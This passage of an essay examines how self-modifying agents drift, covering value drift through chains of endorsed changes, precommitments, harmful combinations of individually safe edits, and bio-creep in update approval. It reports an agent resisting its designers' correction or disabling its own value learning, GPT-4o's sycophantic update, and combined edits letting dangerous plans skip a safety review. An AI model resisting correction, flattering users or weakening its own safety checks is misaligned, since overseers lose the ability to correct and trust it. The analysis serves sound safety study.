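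One commenter thought the danger small, because almost any AI will want to keep its values stable and so has its own reasons to solve the problem. The commenter made an exception for a system that starts out less intelligent than people and improves itself from there. The post's author replied that an AI of human intelligence, or slightly above it, could also misjudge which changes are safe, and that organisations in a race might let an AI adjust its values to improve performance. The point about misjudgement is convincing, because wanting stable values doesn't help an agent that wrongly believes a change will leave them stable.

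### Armstrong's series of selves

A standard can also move because the agent sincerely wants to improve it. In 2013 Armstrong published an objection to coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do roughly what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wish they were. He imagined a series of selves, each of whom chooses the values of the next:

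1. The first wants to care more about other people.
2. The second makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and starts to care more about animals.
3. The third sees no reason to favour humans and decides to care equally about all sentient creatures.
4. The fourth finds the idea of sentience too vague and extends his concern to all living things.
5. The fifth finds the boundary of life vague too, because of cases like viruses, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
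6. The sixth reflects that anything can be beautiful to someone and decides to value everything.
7. The seventh is appalled that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks. He sets out to end all life and preserve the remaining objects in a world where nothing changes.

Nobody pays or drugs these selves, and each endorses the next. Armstrong claimed only that such a series was possible. He would trust the person he wants to be to do the right things, but he would not trust that person to want to become the right person, especially several steps along. He also saw no reason to respect the seventh self's values just because they had developed from his own, since torture could probably make him accept any values. Now that he knew where the path led, he said, he would have to choose a different one. A realistic agent would do the same, because it judges the whole future by its present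 values.

Readers disagreed about where the series goes wrong. One imagined a human telling a young AI to avoid outcomes like this. The AI asks which step is the first forbidden one and what rule forbids it. The human isn't smart enough to answer and asks for an upgrade, so the AI asks for the rule that separates safe upgrades from unsafe ones. Some commenters blamed the first step, because "more altruistic" can mean either caring more about the same people or caring about more kinds of things, and the series switches from one to the other. Another blamed the last step, which they thought was the only one without a plausible reason.

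Another reply was that the fifth self reasons badly. Valuing everything worthwhile means valuing everything valuable, which is circular, and the fifth self should notice this if each self is also more intelligent than the one before. This is a good objection to Armstrong's version of the story, but the general worry remains, because an agent can reason correctly from slightly different values and still reach conclusions the first self would hate.

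The most serious challenge was that the first self has no right to reject the seventh before hearing the arguments in between. One reader gave the example of an eighteenth-century white man who opposes rights for black people because the same reasoning would lead to rights for women. He foresees the next steps correctly and judges them by his present values, but he is wrong to stop. Another commenter proposed that an AI should work out all the later consequences of a change in someone's values and refuse to make the change if the person now dislikes the result. The commenter acknowledged that a committed racist would then never accept the less biased values that better information would give him, and suggested a compromise in which a person's values could move by only two or three steps, with the option of changing that limit later.

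Another suggestion was to let the first and last versions of the mind debate, and to accept the last version's values if it persuaded the first. But the last version might persuade by hypnosis, and might even consider hypnosis an ethical way to talk to a less advanced mind. The proposer then added that neither side could use a method that the other would consider manipulative if it knew all the facts. A critic replied that someone would still have to decide which facts were morally relevant, and that this was a large part of the original problem.

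### Drift or learning

The eighteenth-century example suggests that some changes of standard are learning, and that an agent whose standard could never change would keep its first mistakes forever. Everitt and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of their result. A realistic agent given the wrong utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If they meant it to learn its values gradually, it may modify itself to stop learning, because any later revision is a loss by its present values. A commenter on *Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* made the related point that values can shift because an agent is making them consistent with one another, and that a system in which no value could ever shift might no longer be generally intelligent.

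People face the same difficulty when they decide whether to adopt a child or emigrate. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* explains that such experiences can change a person's values, which causes problems for the usual ways of making decisions. A prospective parent could judge by their current values or by those they will have afterwards, and may reach a different answer depending on which they use.

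Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asked which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve when it can influence them. They compared eight answers and found that each either rewarded undesirable influence or was too cautious. Four of them could also serve as standards for an agent that upgrades itself:

| Whose preferences count | Reason for the choice | Main problem |
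|---|---|---|
| The first version's | Later changes of mind cannot excuse earlier influence | Locks in whatever the person wanted at the start |
| Each version's at the time | The person living through a moment is the one to judge it | Rewards turning people into someone easier to satisfy |
| The last version's | People often judge best in hindsight | Permits almost any influence that the person ends up approving |
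| Every possible version's, all of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | No version loses by the change | Often allows nothing except inaction |

In one example, a recommendation system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob's present self rates the first step at −100, but once he is a conspiracy theorist he rates each further step at +100. If each rating counts equally, the total is positive by the third step, and influencing Bob becomes the best policy. Judging every step by the first version's preferences avoids this, but can also produce absurd results. In an example adapted from Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to hate the life if he achieved it. A system that served his first preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

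In Gandhi's case, the last standard would approve all 100 pills. Requiring every version to agree works better. The original is content with five pills and $5 million, and every later version minds the harm even less, so they can all agree on five. The original would veto any more. But if he had started as a racist, the same rule would let him veto pills that made him less racist. Carroll and colleagues found a similar difficulty in their examples. Changing the story about a case while keeping its mathematics the same could make the same influence seem manipulative or helpful. They conclude that a case's formal structure may not be enough to identify the right standard.

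An outside measure can help where one exists. According to the survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), it must be possible to test standards of behaviour independently of the rule under revision, and to tell authorised changes in human goals from unauthorised drift. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave a coding agent a short statement of values and asked it to improve a program over a series of sessions, each time choosing the change that best advanced those values. One statement favoured bold changes and another favoured caution. The outside measure was a separate program that scored the results on test cases the agent never saw.

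In the main experiment, the agents' values stayed fixed, and the bold agents clearly beat the cautious ones on a problem from a programming contest. When Liang and colleagues let the agents rewrite their own values on that problem, the bold agents did worse than before and the cautious ones did better. The spread of scores among all the groups shrank to about a third of its earlier size. The value statements tended to grow to several times their original length, and most became highly specific to the task.

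The same freedom to revise therefore hurt agents that started with useful values and helped agents that started with unhelpful ones. The outside score distinguished these cases. But it measures success at one programming task, and Liang and colleagues point out that a higher score does not make a set of values ethically better. There is no agreed outside test for values themselves.

### No neutral way to tell insight from corruption

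One popular view in ethics doesn't settle which changes to an agent count as learning and which as corruption, and a philosopher who long treated that view as his best guess has explained why. On this view, people should value whatever they would value in an idealized state, with more information and better reasoning. A change would then count as learning if it brought an agent closer to that state, and as corruption if it led away.

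His examples are cases where a person's values change without any error of fact or logic. Suppose a certain novel contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether an ideal version of herself would have read it. She may regard the book as brainwashing before she reads it, but she will regard it as a revelation afterwards. Rejecting influences that could have persuaded her of anything does not help much. People grow attached to their home towns in a way that would have worked just as well with another town, and most of them do not regard that as corruption. Some harmful ideas may also persuade people precisely because of their content.

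Each of the three ways to define the ideal state has a problem. The first is to define it without mentioning anyone's values, for example as having full information. But facts alone don't tell a person how to settle a conflict between two things she values, and she might reach different values if she learned the same facts in a different order. The second is to use her present values to choose the procedure for reaching it. Those values may conflict about that too, and if they don't, her present view of how to improve becomes the one thing she can never be wrong about. The third is to let her ideal self choose the procedure, which is circular. Almost any process that changes people's values could pass this test, because people who have been through it will tend to approve of it, as 0%-Gandhi would probably approve of the pills.

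Another proposal is to judge a change by how it came about, regardless of where it led. It is acceptable to come to love jazz gradually after going to concerts out of curiosity, but not because a cult used drugs and psychological pressure. On this account, the difference is that the concertgoer directed the process and could have stopped it at any point. This explains what is wrong with coercion, but it doesn't rule out Gandhi's changes. He takes every pill freely and can stop whenever he likes, though he wants to stop less with each pill.

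Some changes are still easy to classify. By his own present standard, a man who wants gin and is about to drink petrol by mistake should welcome the correction. Different ways of idealizing a person may also agree on a lot. For example, hardly any plausible version of a person would want to spend their life eating bricks. An agent can therefore accept upgrades that correct its mistakes about how to get what it already wants, and reject those that every plausible version of it would regret. For the changes in between, it has to choose which versions of itself to trust, and it will make that choice using the standard it has at the time.

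### Commitments made in advance

Alexander suggests that Gandhi set a limit before his standard changes. Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. The line at 95% would then be a Schelling point, an arbitrary place that works as a boundary because people treat it as special. Quinn gave the self-torturer similar advice, but Gandhi's plan has to bind someone who no longer shares the values behind it.

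Each device relies on something that the pills don't change. An oath will stop 95%-Gandhi from taking more pills only if he still keeps his word. The friend's threat will stop him only if he values his possessions more than the $95 million he could earn from the other 95 pills. The friend must also be willing to carry out the threat, must keep the possessions out of Gandhi's reach, and should not be taking the pills too.

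The commitment may have to be very reliable. Suppose the original thinks that becoming a murderer would be as bad as losing $1 billion. Five pills earn him $5 million, so he should take them only if the chance that the commitment fails is below about 0.5%. Otherwise he should refuse the first pill.

Some commitments need no outside enforcer. Alexander describes playing a computer game in the evening and wanting to stop at midnight. At midnight another ten minutes seems worth it, and at 12:10 so does another ten. He can make himself stop if he sees the choice as midnight or all night, because no later time stands out as a natural place to quit. 95%-Gandhi could use the same reasoning. He still has nearly all of the original's horror of murder, so if he believes that the sixth pill will lead to the hundredth, he will refuse it by his own standard. This works only in the early steps, while he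 still dreads the final result. It also fails if he thinks he can hold just as firmly to a limit of 90%, which Alexander expects him to want.

A promise stored in a self-rewriting program's own code is like the oath, because a later version may be able to delete it. Something outside the program has to fill the friend's role. In the main experiment by Liang and colleagues, the surrounding software restored the original value statement before every session, so no agent could pass on an edited one. The researchers enforced the commitment, which lasted only as long as they controlled that software.

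A commitment that prevents a mind's values from being corrupted will also prevent them from being corrected. One of Armstrong's commenters imagined children who learn that adults care more about work and less about play, and who look for a way to avoid changing like this. If they could bind their future selves, they would probably regret it. Gandhi could allow for this by letting his friend release him from the oath if he gives a good enough reason. But the friend would have no neutral procedure for telling a real insight from a clever excuse.

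A commitment also covers only the changes it names. Gandhi's oath limits one kind of pill, and would not stop him from taking another that made him careless about oaths without changing his reluctance to murder. *Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* similarly raises the possibility that a shift in one of an AI's settings makes shifts in others more likely. An agent could then respect the limit on each setting and still become something its first version would have refused to be.

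## Changes that do harm only in combination

An agent can also go wrong through changes that are harmless by themselves and don't alter its standard of judgement. Two changes have an interaction effect if together they do something that neither does alone. An agent that examines them one at a time may correctly judge each to be harmless without the other, and so approve a harmful combination.

Suppose an agent considers 1,000 plans a month, of which 50 are dangerous. A slow safety review stops all 50. The agent's memory labels 300 of the plans "routine" because they closely match plans that have worked before, and none of these is dangerous. The agent then makes two edits. Edit A saves time by skipping the review for routine plans. Edit B simplifies the labelling by counting a plan as routine unless it resembles one that has failed, which puts the label on 900 plans, 40 of them dangerous.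 With either edit alone, the review would still stop all 50 dangerous plans, but together the edits let 40 of them skip it.

| Edits in place | Plans labelled routine | Plans that skip the review | Dangerous plans that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| B only | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 900 | 900 | 40 |

If D is the number of dangerous plans that go ahead, the interaction effect is

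D(both) − D(A only) − D(B only) + D(neither) = 40 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 40

When losses simply add up, this quantity is zero, and an agent can limit the total loss by allowing less loss at each step. Here, both edits would pass even with a tolerance of zero if the agent tested each one on the original version.

### Parts that evolved together

Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human brains would be hard to upgrade because each part evolved among the others and works properly only while they behave as they usually do. Evolution has tested brains over thousands of generations, but only under the conditions that ancestral brains met. He thought that enlarging the frontal cortex further to make people cleverer still would probably break something, even though it had grown as humans evolved.

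Yudkowsky's main example was Williams syndrome, which results from a missing stretch of chromosome 7. People with the syndrome are extremely sociable and often speak early and fluently, but struggle with arithmetic and simple shapes. Yudkowsky followed an explanation by Terrence Deacon, who writes on the evolution of the brain. The rear of the cortex is smaller than usual in these people, while the frontal part is about its normal size, so frontal signals dominate the weakened signals that compete with them. If Deacon is right, a part of the brain can start to malfunction without changing at all, because the parts around it have changed. Yudkowsky's readers raised doubts. One suggested that people with the syndrome talk well because talking is what they can practise, and another pointed out that they make characteristic grammatical errors.

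Yudkowsky also expected each accepted change to use up some of the brain's robustness. Suppose a brain works normally as long as its chemistry stays within five units of its natural balance, and each enhancement shifts it one unit in the same direction. The first five enhancements seem harmless and the sixth causes a breakdown, although it is no bigger than the others and would have been harmless on its own. Tests of everyday behaviour would give no warning, but an agent could get a warning by putting a copy of each new version under increasing strain and recording how much strain makes it fail.

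Some damage might also appear only after testing has ended. Yudkowsky warned that certain kinds of madness could take a while to develop, so a person who tried an enhancement on a copy of themselves might end the trial too soon. A person's goals might also shift slightly with each change in emotional balance, without the person noticing.

Several readers thought he had made brains sound too fragile. People often recover abilities after severe brain damage, and one reader proposed enlarging the frontal cortex slightly, then waiting a few years for the brain to adapt before enlarging it again. Another noted that organs are modular enough for kidney transplants to work. However, a system that resists accidental disturbance may also resist deliberate improvement, which would make a robust brain harder to upgrade.

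### Clean designs and learned systems

Yudkowsky contrasted the brain with a modular, cleanly designed AI, which he thought could make a billion upgrades in a row with deterministic guarantees of correctness. A reader objected that no intelligent system can know everything about how it would behave. Yudkowsky replied that the relevant theorems rule out a method that works for every program, but that engineers can choose programs they understand. The reader then made the better objection that even if an agent proved a new memory worked correctly in isolation, this would not show that the whole agent was better off with it in an unpredictable environment. Edits A and B illustrate the problem, since each meets its specification.

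Yudkowsky suggested that a superior AI might upgrade a human brain by changing one part while also adjusting the five that depend on it and the twenty that depend on those. That would prevent some interaction effects, but it would change 26 parts in one step. Premise 1, that a small change leaves most of the checker as it was, favours changing one part at a time. An agent whose parts closely depend on one another may therefore have to choose between a small step that disrupts other parts and a large step that leaves fewer parts unchanged to judge it.

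Language models resemble the brain in this respect. Training adjusts billions of weights together, so each weight suits the values of the others, and no designer specified what any particular weight should do. Unlike brains, though, models are easy to copy exactly, test thousands of times in parallel and restore. Training also scores the output of the whole model and so adjusts its parts to one another, which makes it less risky than combining parts that were never trained together.

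Engineers can merge separately trained models by combining their weights into one model. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that a merged model may show unsafe behaviour that none of its constituents showed, and may be easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its safety training). According to the survey, testing a merged model's safety on every possible input is infeasible.

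*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports a milder result. Its experiments blended each of two models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with its own base model, in nine steps from 10% to 90%. The blends lost some of their safety training, and their safety scores on a test of toxic language fell towards those of the base models, but their scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed nearly flat. However, a model differs from its base model by only one set of changes, so these blends can't show how two independently developed sets would affect each other.

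### Faults that cancel out

Repairing one error can also do harm if that error was cancelling out another. Suppose an agent estimates both the benefits and the costs of its plans at twice their real size. The errors cancel when it compares the two, so it chooses correctly. If it repairs only its estimates of benefits, it will reject a plan with a real benefit of 100 and a real cost of 80, because it compares 100 with 160. Repairing only its estimates of costs would instead lead it to accept a plan with a real benefit of 60 and a real cost of 100, because it would compare 120 with 100.

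Two participants in an online discussion of AI safety disagreed about how much such combinations matter. One argued that bugs usually make a system less effective without making it dangerous. For example, a bug penalized OpenAI's bots for reaching level 25 in a competitive computer game, but they still played well. A careful agent would try each change on a copy, notice any harm, and then either restore the old version or look for the fault that combined with the change.

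The other participant imagined a program that minimises when it should maximise, and whose goal has the wrong sign. It behaves correctly until someone fixes only one of these errors, and then it pursues the opposite of its intended goal. The first participant replied that anyone would notice this almost immediately. The sceptic was more worried about changes to the way a program modifies itself, and mentioned Eurisko, an early program that could damage itself so badly that its programmer had to notice and restart it.

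The first participant is right about errors with quick, obvious effects, including a reversed goal. The doubled estimates are harder to notice. If benefits appear within days but harms take years, an agent that has repaired only its estimates of harms will start accepting bad plans and see good results for a long time. By contrast, an agent that has repaired only its estimates of benefits will soon notice that it is rejecting nearly every plan.

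Phil Goetz describes something similar in people in *Reason as memetic immune disorder*. Many people say that the Bible is the word of God but ignore its more extreme rules, and someone who loses this blind spot while keeping the belief may become a zealot. In another example, quoted in *Memetic Immune System*, Goetz says that Americans once believed all people are equal but had blind spots so large that the belief did not lead them to free slaves or let women vote. Losing those blind spots was clearly good, so an agent shouldn't preserve two faults merely because they balance.

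Checking every step can nevertheless preserve faults that offset each other. An agent with doubled estimates will find that repairing either fault alone makes its decisions worse, so it will reject both repairs and keep both faults. To remove the faults, it has to test the two repairs together. Programmers face a related problem called fault coupling, in which a set of tests detects each of two faults alone but misses them in combination. Okun, Black and Yesha (2004) proved that this does not happen for some important classes of fault in a restricted kind of logical expression. Outside such cases, an agent that has tested for each fault separately can't assume that its tests would detect both at once.

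### Counting the pairs

Each of n changes can pair with n − 1 others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2

For 100 changes this is 4,950. There are also 161,700 groups of three. If each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, independently of the others, the risk grows as follows:

| Changes | Pairs | Expected number of harmful pairs | Chance of at least one |
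|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.0045 | About 0.4% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 50 | Almost 100% |

An agent can check one change at a time without running 4,950 separate checks for pairs. When it considers its hundredth change, a copy with that change installed contains all 100 and therefore every pair. If the agent tests the whole copy at each step, it can find a harmful combination as soon as the last change in it is added. In the safety review example, an agent that has already adopted edit A and then tests its whole decision process with edit B will see dangerous plans going ahead. It will miss them if it tests only whether the new labels are simpler, or if it tries edit B on the original version.

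Testing the whole system prevents some of the damage from harmful pairs, but only by rejecting upgrades. On the same assumptions, the tenth change has about a 0.1% chance of clashing with an earlier one, and the thousandth has a 9.5% chance. An agent that has already made many changes would therefore have to reject more good ideas, or redesign them to fit the earlier changes.

Pairs of upgrades matter more when the upgrades come from separate sources. Suppose two copies of an agent each adopt 50 upgrades and test the whole system at every step. Each copy has tested 1,225 pairs. If the agent merges the two sets, it gets 4,950 pairs at once, and 2,500 of them combine upgrades that have never run together in a working system.

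### The genetic snowball

Biologists have studied a natural version of this merger. Hybrids between species are often sterile or die young, and early evolutionists wondered how natural selection could produce this. William Bateson, Theodosius Dobzhansky and H. J. Muller each arrived at the same explanation. Suppose an ancestral species has the genes aabb. In one isolated population A replaces a, giving AAbb, and in another B replaces b, giving aaBB. Both populations are healthy, but their hybrids carry both A and B, which may not work well together. A study of computer-simulated evolution, *Biophysics and population size constrains speciation in an evolutionary model*, emphasises that this combination could not have arisen in either population on its own.

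Orr (1995), in *The Population Genetics of Speciation*, calculated how fast such incompatibilities should build up. If K genetic differences separate two species and any untested pair might be incompatible, the number of incompatibilities grows in proportion to K(K − 1), or roughly K². Biologists call this the snowball effect. If differences accumulate at a steady rate, species separated for twice as long should have about four times as many incompatible pairs.

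Matute, Butler and colleagues (2010), in *A Test of the Snowball Theory for the Rate of Evolution*, tested the prediction on two pairs of fruit fly species. One pair had separated about 5.4 million years ago and the other about 12.8 million years ago, or 2.4 times as long. Jerry Coyne, a co-author, gives the results in *Our new Science paper* (2010) on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. About 10 genes made hybrids of the younger pair inviable, compared with about 65 for the older pair. The ratio was 6.5, and the theory predicted at least 5.8. Moyle and Nakazato published a similar test on plants of the genus *Solanum* in the same issue of *Science*. The number of genes behind seed sterility snowballed, but the number behind pollen sterility did not.

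Two pairs of fly species are a small sample, as Coyne acknowledges, and later work has made the evidence less clear. *Maximization through optimization?*, a review of hybrid performance, accepts the support from flies and tomatoes but notes that a re-analysis calls for caution. According to *Fisher’s Geometric Model as a Tool to Study Speciation*, a rival model predicts that incompatibilities grow in proportion to the number of differences, with no snowball. *The evolution of hybrid fitness during speciation* finds the evidence for a snowball weak and suggests this is because beneficial interactions also build up within each population, and their number grows nearly as fast as the number of new interactions in hybrids. Counting pairs of changes gives the number of possible harmful interactions, but not how many will actually do harm.

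The biology is also less discouraging for a single chain of upgrades than the word "snowball" suggests. Within a population, natural selection acts on each new gene in bodies that already carry the others. Orr's model therefore concerns genes that are harmless in their own species and do harm only in combination with genes from another. An agent that makes its upgrades in one line and tests the whole system each time is like a single population, while one that collects upgrades from many copies and installs them together is more like a hybrid.

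### Tests of the whole system that still miss

Testing the whole system reveals a harmful combination only if the test measures that harm. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company often tests adjustments to training separately, then combines them and evaluates the result. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal used in training, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

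OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. The evaluations generally looked good and a small group of users liked the model, but no launch test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and the company released it anyway. The harm may not have come only from combining the changes, because each change might have added a little sycophancy of its own. Either way, a test for sycophancy might have caught the problem.

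Safety can also decline while other measures improve. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for generative models, found that harmless-looking fine-tuning often brought back harmful behaviour while output quality stayed stable or rose. Repeated fine-tuning may worsen the decline. *SafeAnchor* (2026) points out that existing defences protect a model's safety training through one round of fine-tuning but do not address the cumulative erosion from training on one subject after another. Some of that erosion may be the sum of separate harms from each round rather than an interaction between them, but a quality score would miss either just as easily.

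Other harms appear only under particular conditions. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examines how many conditions must coincide before a program fails. For example, two conditions must coincide if a microwave oven fails only when its power is on high and its timer is at 20 minutes. The researchers analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of other software. Testing every pair of settings would have found 97% of 109 flaws in recalled medical devices, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six.

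These conditions are inputs and settings, not edits, so the study doesn't show how many upgrades it takes to cause a fault. It does suggest that one version can be tested thoroughly with a practical number of tests. A device with 20 inputs, each with 10 possible values, has 10²⁰ combinations. But each test covers many pairs of values, and one tool covered every pair in 180 tests. Covering every group of four might take about 20,000. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, recommends testing all groups of four to six conditions for strong assurance, but warns that this still cannot guarantee finding every defect.

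An agent's judgement is harder to test in this way because it has no short list of inputs. For example, nobody would have listed "fishing trip" as an input for the model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on poisonous recipes. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that their method may be less effective when a failure depends on a sequence of events. The Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, for example, failed after a complex series of events left critical processes waiting for one another.

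Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had a fault of this kind in 2026. To speed up sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, engineers made the program clear its old reasoning once, when the user returned. Because of a bug, it kept clearing its reasoning on every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the change passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of test, and use by the company's own staff. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions and made it harder to reproduce. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

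### Testing and undoing several changes together

When a fault appears, an agent has to find out which changes cause it. Anthropic had to do this in April 2026 after it added an instruction to Claude Code's prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads, telling it to keep its text short. Weeks of tests had shown no loss, but the instruction hurt coding in combination with other changes to the prompt. Engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of tests, and one test showed a 3% drop. They could then delete the harmful instruction and keep the rest. Removing a line from the complete prompt can reveal interactions with the remaining lines that would be missed by testing the line on its own.

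An agent can test every pair of 100 separable changes in all four possible states (neither change, both, or either one alone) with only 16 versions. It numbers the changes from 1 to 100 and writes each number with seven binary digits. For each digit, it builds one version with only the changes that have a 1 in that position and another with only those that have a 0. Any two changes differ in at least one digit, so at least one version contains the first without the second and another contains the second without the first. The original contains neither, and the current version contains both. The agent may need further tests to identify a harmful pair, because every version except the original contains many pairs.

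The method works for prompts and modular code, but less well for successive rounds of training, because each round adjusts weights that earlier rounds have already changed. An engineer usually can't remove the fortieth round and keep the next sixty exactly as they were.

Catching harms that appear slowly takes time as well as good tests. After its investigation, Anthropic promised longer trial periods and gradual release for changes that might make Claude less capable. If a harm can take 30 days to appear and an agent makes one change a day, the agent always has about 30 changes on trial, which form 435 pairs. At one change a week, it has about four, which form six pairs. When something goes wrong, slower upgrading leaves fewer possible causes to check and fewer later changes that depend on the faulty one.

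Undoing a single change is sometimes enough, as in the safety review example, where removing either edit restores the safeguard. But removing change 40 from a chain of 100 produces a version that has never existed. If change 41 compensated for a fault in change 40, change 41 now corrects an error that is no longer there. Undoing only the latest change can also leave too little room for the next one. In the example of the brain that tolerates five units of imbalance, reversing the sixth enhancement stops the breakdown but leaves the brain at its limit.

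Restoring a version saved before the trouble began avoids both problems. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, replacing the whole update with the previous version in about 24 hours. An agent that goes back 30 steps can recover the good changes by reapplying them one at a time and testing the whole system after each, with the test that revealed the fault added to the checks.

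## Which earlier version to compare with

An agent that stores its old versions can return to them and also use them to judge new proposals. The reference version is the version or fixed test that the agent compares a proposal with. In most of the examples so far, this was the incumbent, the version in use, and small losses added up because each comparison covered only one step. The agent could instead compare each proposal with its first version, every version it has approved, or a test that someone keeps outside the agent.

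### Four choices of reference

Suppose that the standard of judgement stays the same and that the agent can measure scores exactly. Let q(0) be the score of the first version, q(n) the score of the incumbent and ε the tolerance. The lowest score that passes depends on the reference:

- the last version: q(n) − ε
- the first version: q(0) − ε
- every approved version: max[q(0), q(1), …, q(n)] − ε
- an outside test with a fixed pass mark c: c

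The third line contains a maximum because a proposal that comes within ε of every approved version must come within ε of the best one. The table applies these rules to an agent that started at 0.70, has improved to 0.80 and now makes 20 more upgrades with ε = 0.01.

| Reference | Lowest score after 20 more upgrades | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Last version | 0.60 | Small losses add up |
| First version | 0.69 | The agent can lose everything it has gained since the start |
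| Every approved version | 0.79 | The agent can't give up more than 0.01 on any measure, whatever it would gain on others |
| Outside test with a pass mark of 0.75 | 0.75 | The test ignores losses above the pass mark and anything it doesn't measure |

Comparing a new version with every approved version protects best against decline, but it is the strictest rule. If speed is one of the measures and the tolerance is 1%, an agent that uses this rule can't accept a version that is 2% slower, even if it is 20% more accurate.

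### Bio-creep in drug trials

Medical statisticians use the term "bio-creep" for the decline that can follow when each product is compared only with the one before. Once an effective drug exists, researchers often test a new one against it instead of a placebo, to check that the new drug is not worse by more than an agreed amount, called the non-inferiority margin. A drug that passes may be worth having because it is cheaper or has fewer side effects. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, describe bio-creep as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparison for the next generation of trials.

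Suppose drug A prevents four more headaches a month than a placebo, and each new drug passes its trial if it falls short of the previous one by no more than a margin of one headache. B can pass while preventing three more than the placebo, C while preventing two more, and by drug E there may be no benefit left. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine trials, points out that such losses can go unnoticed because no later trial measures A's original benefit again. It recommends basing the margin at least partly on the placebo-controlled trials that first showed the reference drug to work.

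A non-inferiority trial also needs a trustworthy reference. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* points out that showing two untested therapies to be about equally good gives little evidence that either works.

Sloppy comparisons make the problem worse. In some trials, patients in one group take the other group's drug, which makes the two drugs look more alike. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, when just 10% of patients switch, the chance of wrongly declaring a drug non-inferior can rise from the intended 2.5% to as much as 8–10%. An agent would likewise make two versions of itself look more alike if it let the candidate use the incumbent's faculties on hard test cases.

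### A simulation of updates to medical software

In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed letting manufacturers follow a plan agreed in advance when updating medical software that learns from data. The proposal did not specify how to decide which updates to accept. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) uses simulations to compare several rules for doing so.

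The simulated programs decide whether a patient has a disease. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients that a program detects, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it identifies as healthy. An update is acceptable if it loses no more than 0.05 on either measure and improves at least one. The rules differ in which earlier versions they compare the update with.

In the first simulation, every proposal loses half a margin (0.025) on one measure and gains a quarter of a margin (0.0125) on the other, and the two measures take turns. After two approvals, each measure has lost 0.025 and regained 0.0125, so both are down by 0.0125. If the scores were known exactly, the first few proposals would compare with the two references as follows:

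| Updates adopted | Change in sensitivity since the start | Change in specificity since the start | Acceptable to the version before? | Acceptable to the first version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.025 | +0.0125 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | −0.0125 | −0.0125 | Yes | No |
| 3 | −0.0375 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | −0.025 | −0.025 | Yes | No |
| 10 | −0.0625 | −0.0625 | Yes | No |

The second update is still well within the margin of the first version, but it fails the comparison because it is no better than the first version in either respect. The requirement to be better at something therefore stops the decline much earlier than the margin would.

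In the second simulation, the proposals improve for 15 rounds and then alternate between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. Feng and colleagues considered this more realistic, because a manufacturer is unlikely to submit only bad updates. The next table gives averages over 50 runs of each simulation. Specificity was almost the same as sensitivity throughout.

| Rule | Steady decline: updates approved | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: updates approved | Rise and fall: final sensitivity |
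|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 0 | 0.788 | 0 | 0.697 |
| Approve everything | All | Program becomes useless | 98 | 0.711 |
| Compare with the last version | 8.9 | 0.715 | 2.7 | 0.801 |
| Compare with the first version | 1.2 | 0.779 | 42.4 | 0.749 |
| Compare with every approved version | 1.0 | 0.778 | 1.9 | 0.799 |

When proposals got steadily worse, comparing each one with the last version let sensitivity and specificity both fall by about seven percentage points. The final program would have failed a direct comparison with the first. Comparing proposals with the first version alone protected the program almost as well as comparing them with every approved version.

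When the quality of the proposals rose and fell, comparison with the first version performed worst of the rules that included a test. The first version had a sensitivity of only about 0.70, so once the program had improved to 0.80, almost any proposal still compared well with it. The rule approved about 42 updates and accepted declines as readily as improvements. Comparison with the last version did well this time because the declining proposals improved nothing, and the rule required some improvement.

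Only comparison with every approved version did well in both simulations. The two policies that used it also limited wrong approvals within a moving window of 15 rounds, so the choice of reference doesn't fully explain their success. But the arithmetic of the first simulation shows why this comparison would stop a steady decline even without that limit.

Feng and colleagues designed the declining proposals to provoke bio-creep. When they instead simulated a manufacturer that retrained the same kind of model on more and more data, sensitivity ended between 0.952 and 0.958 under every rule that tested updates. An agent that looks for ways to save time or memory is closer to the first simulation, because many of its proposals will trade a little of one thing for some of another.

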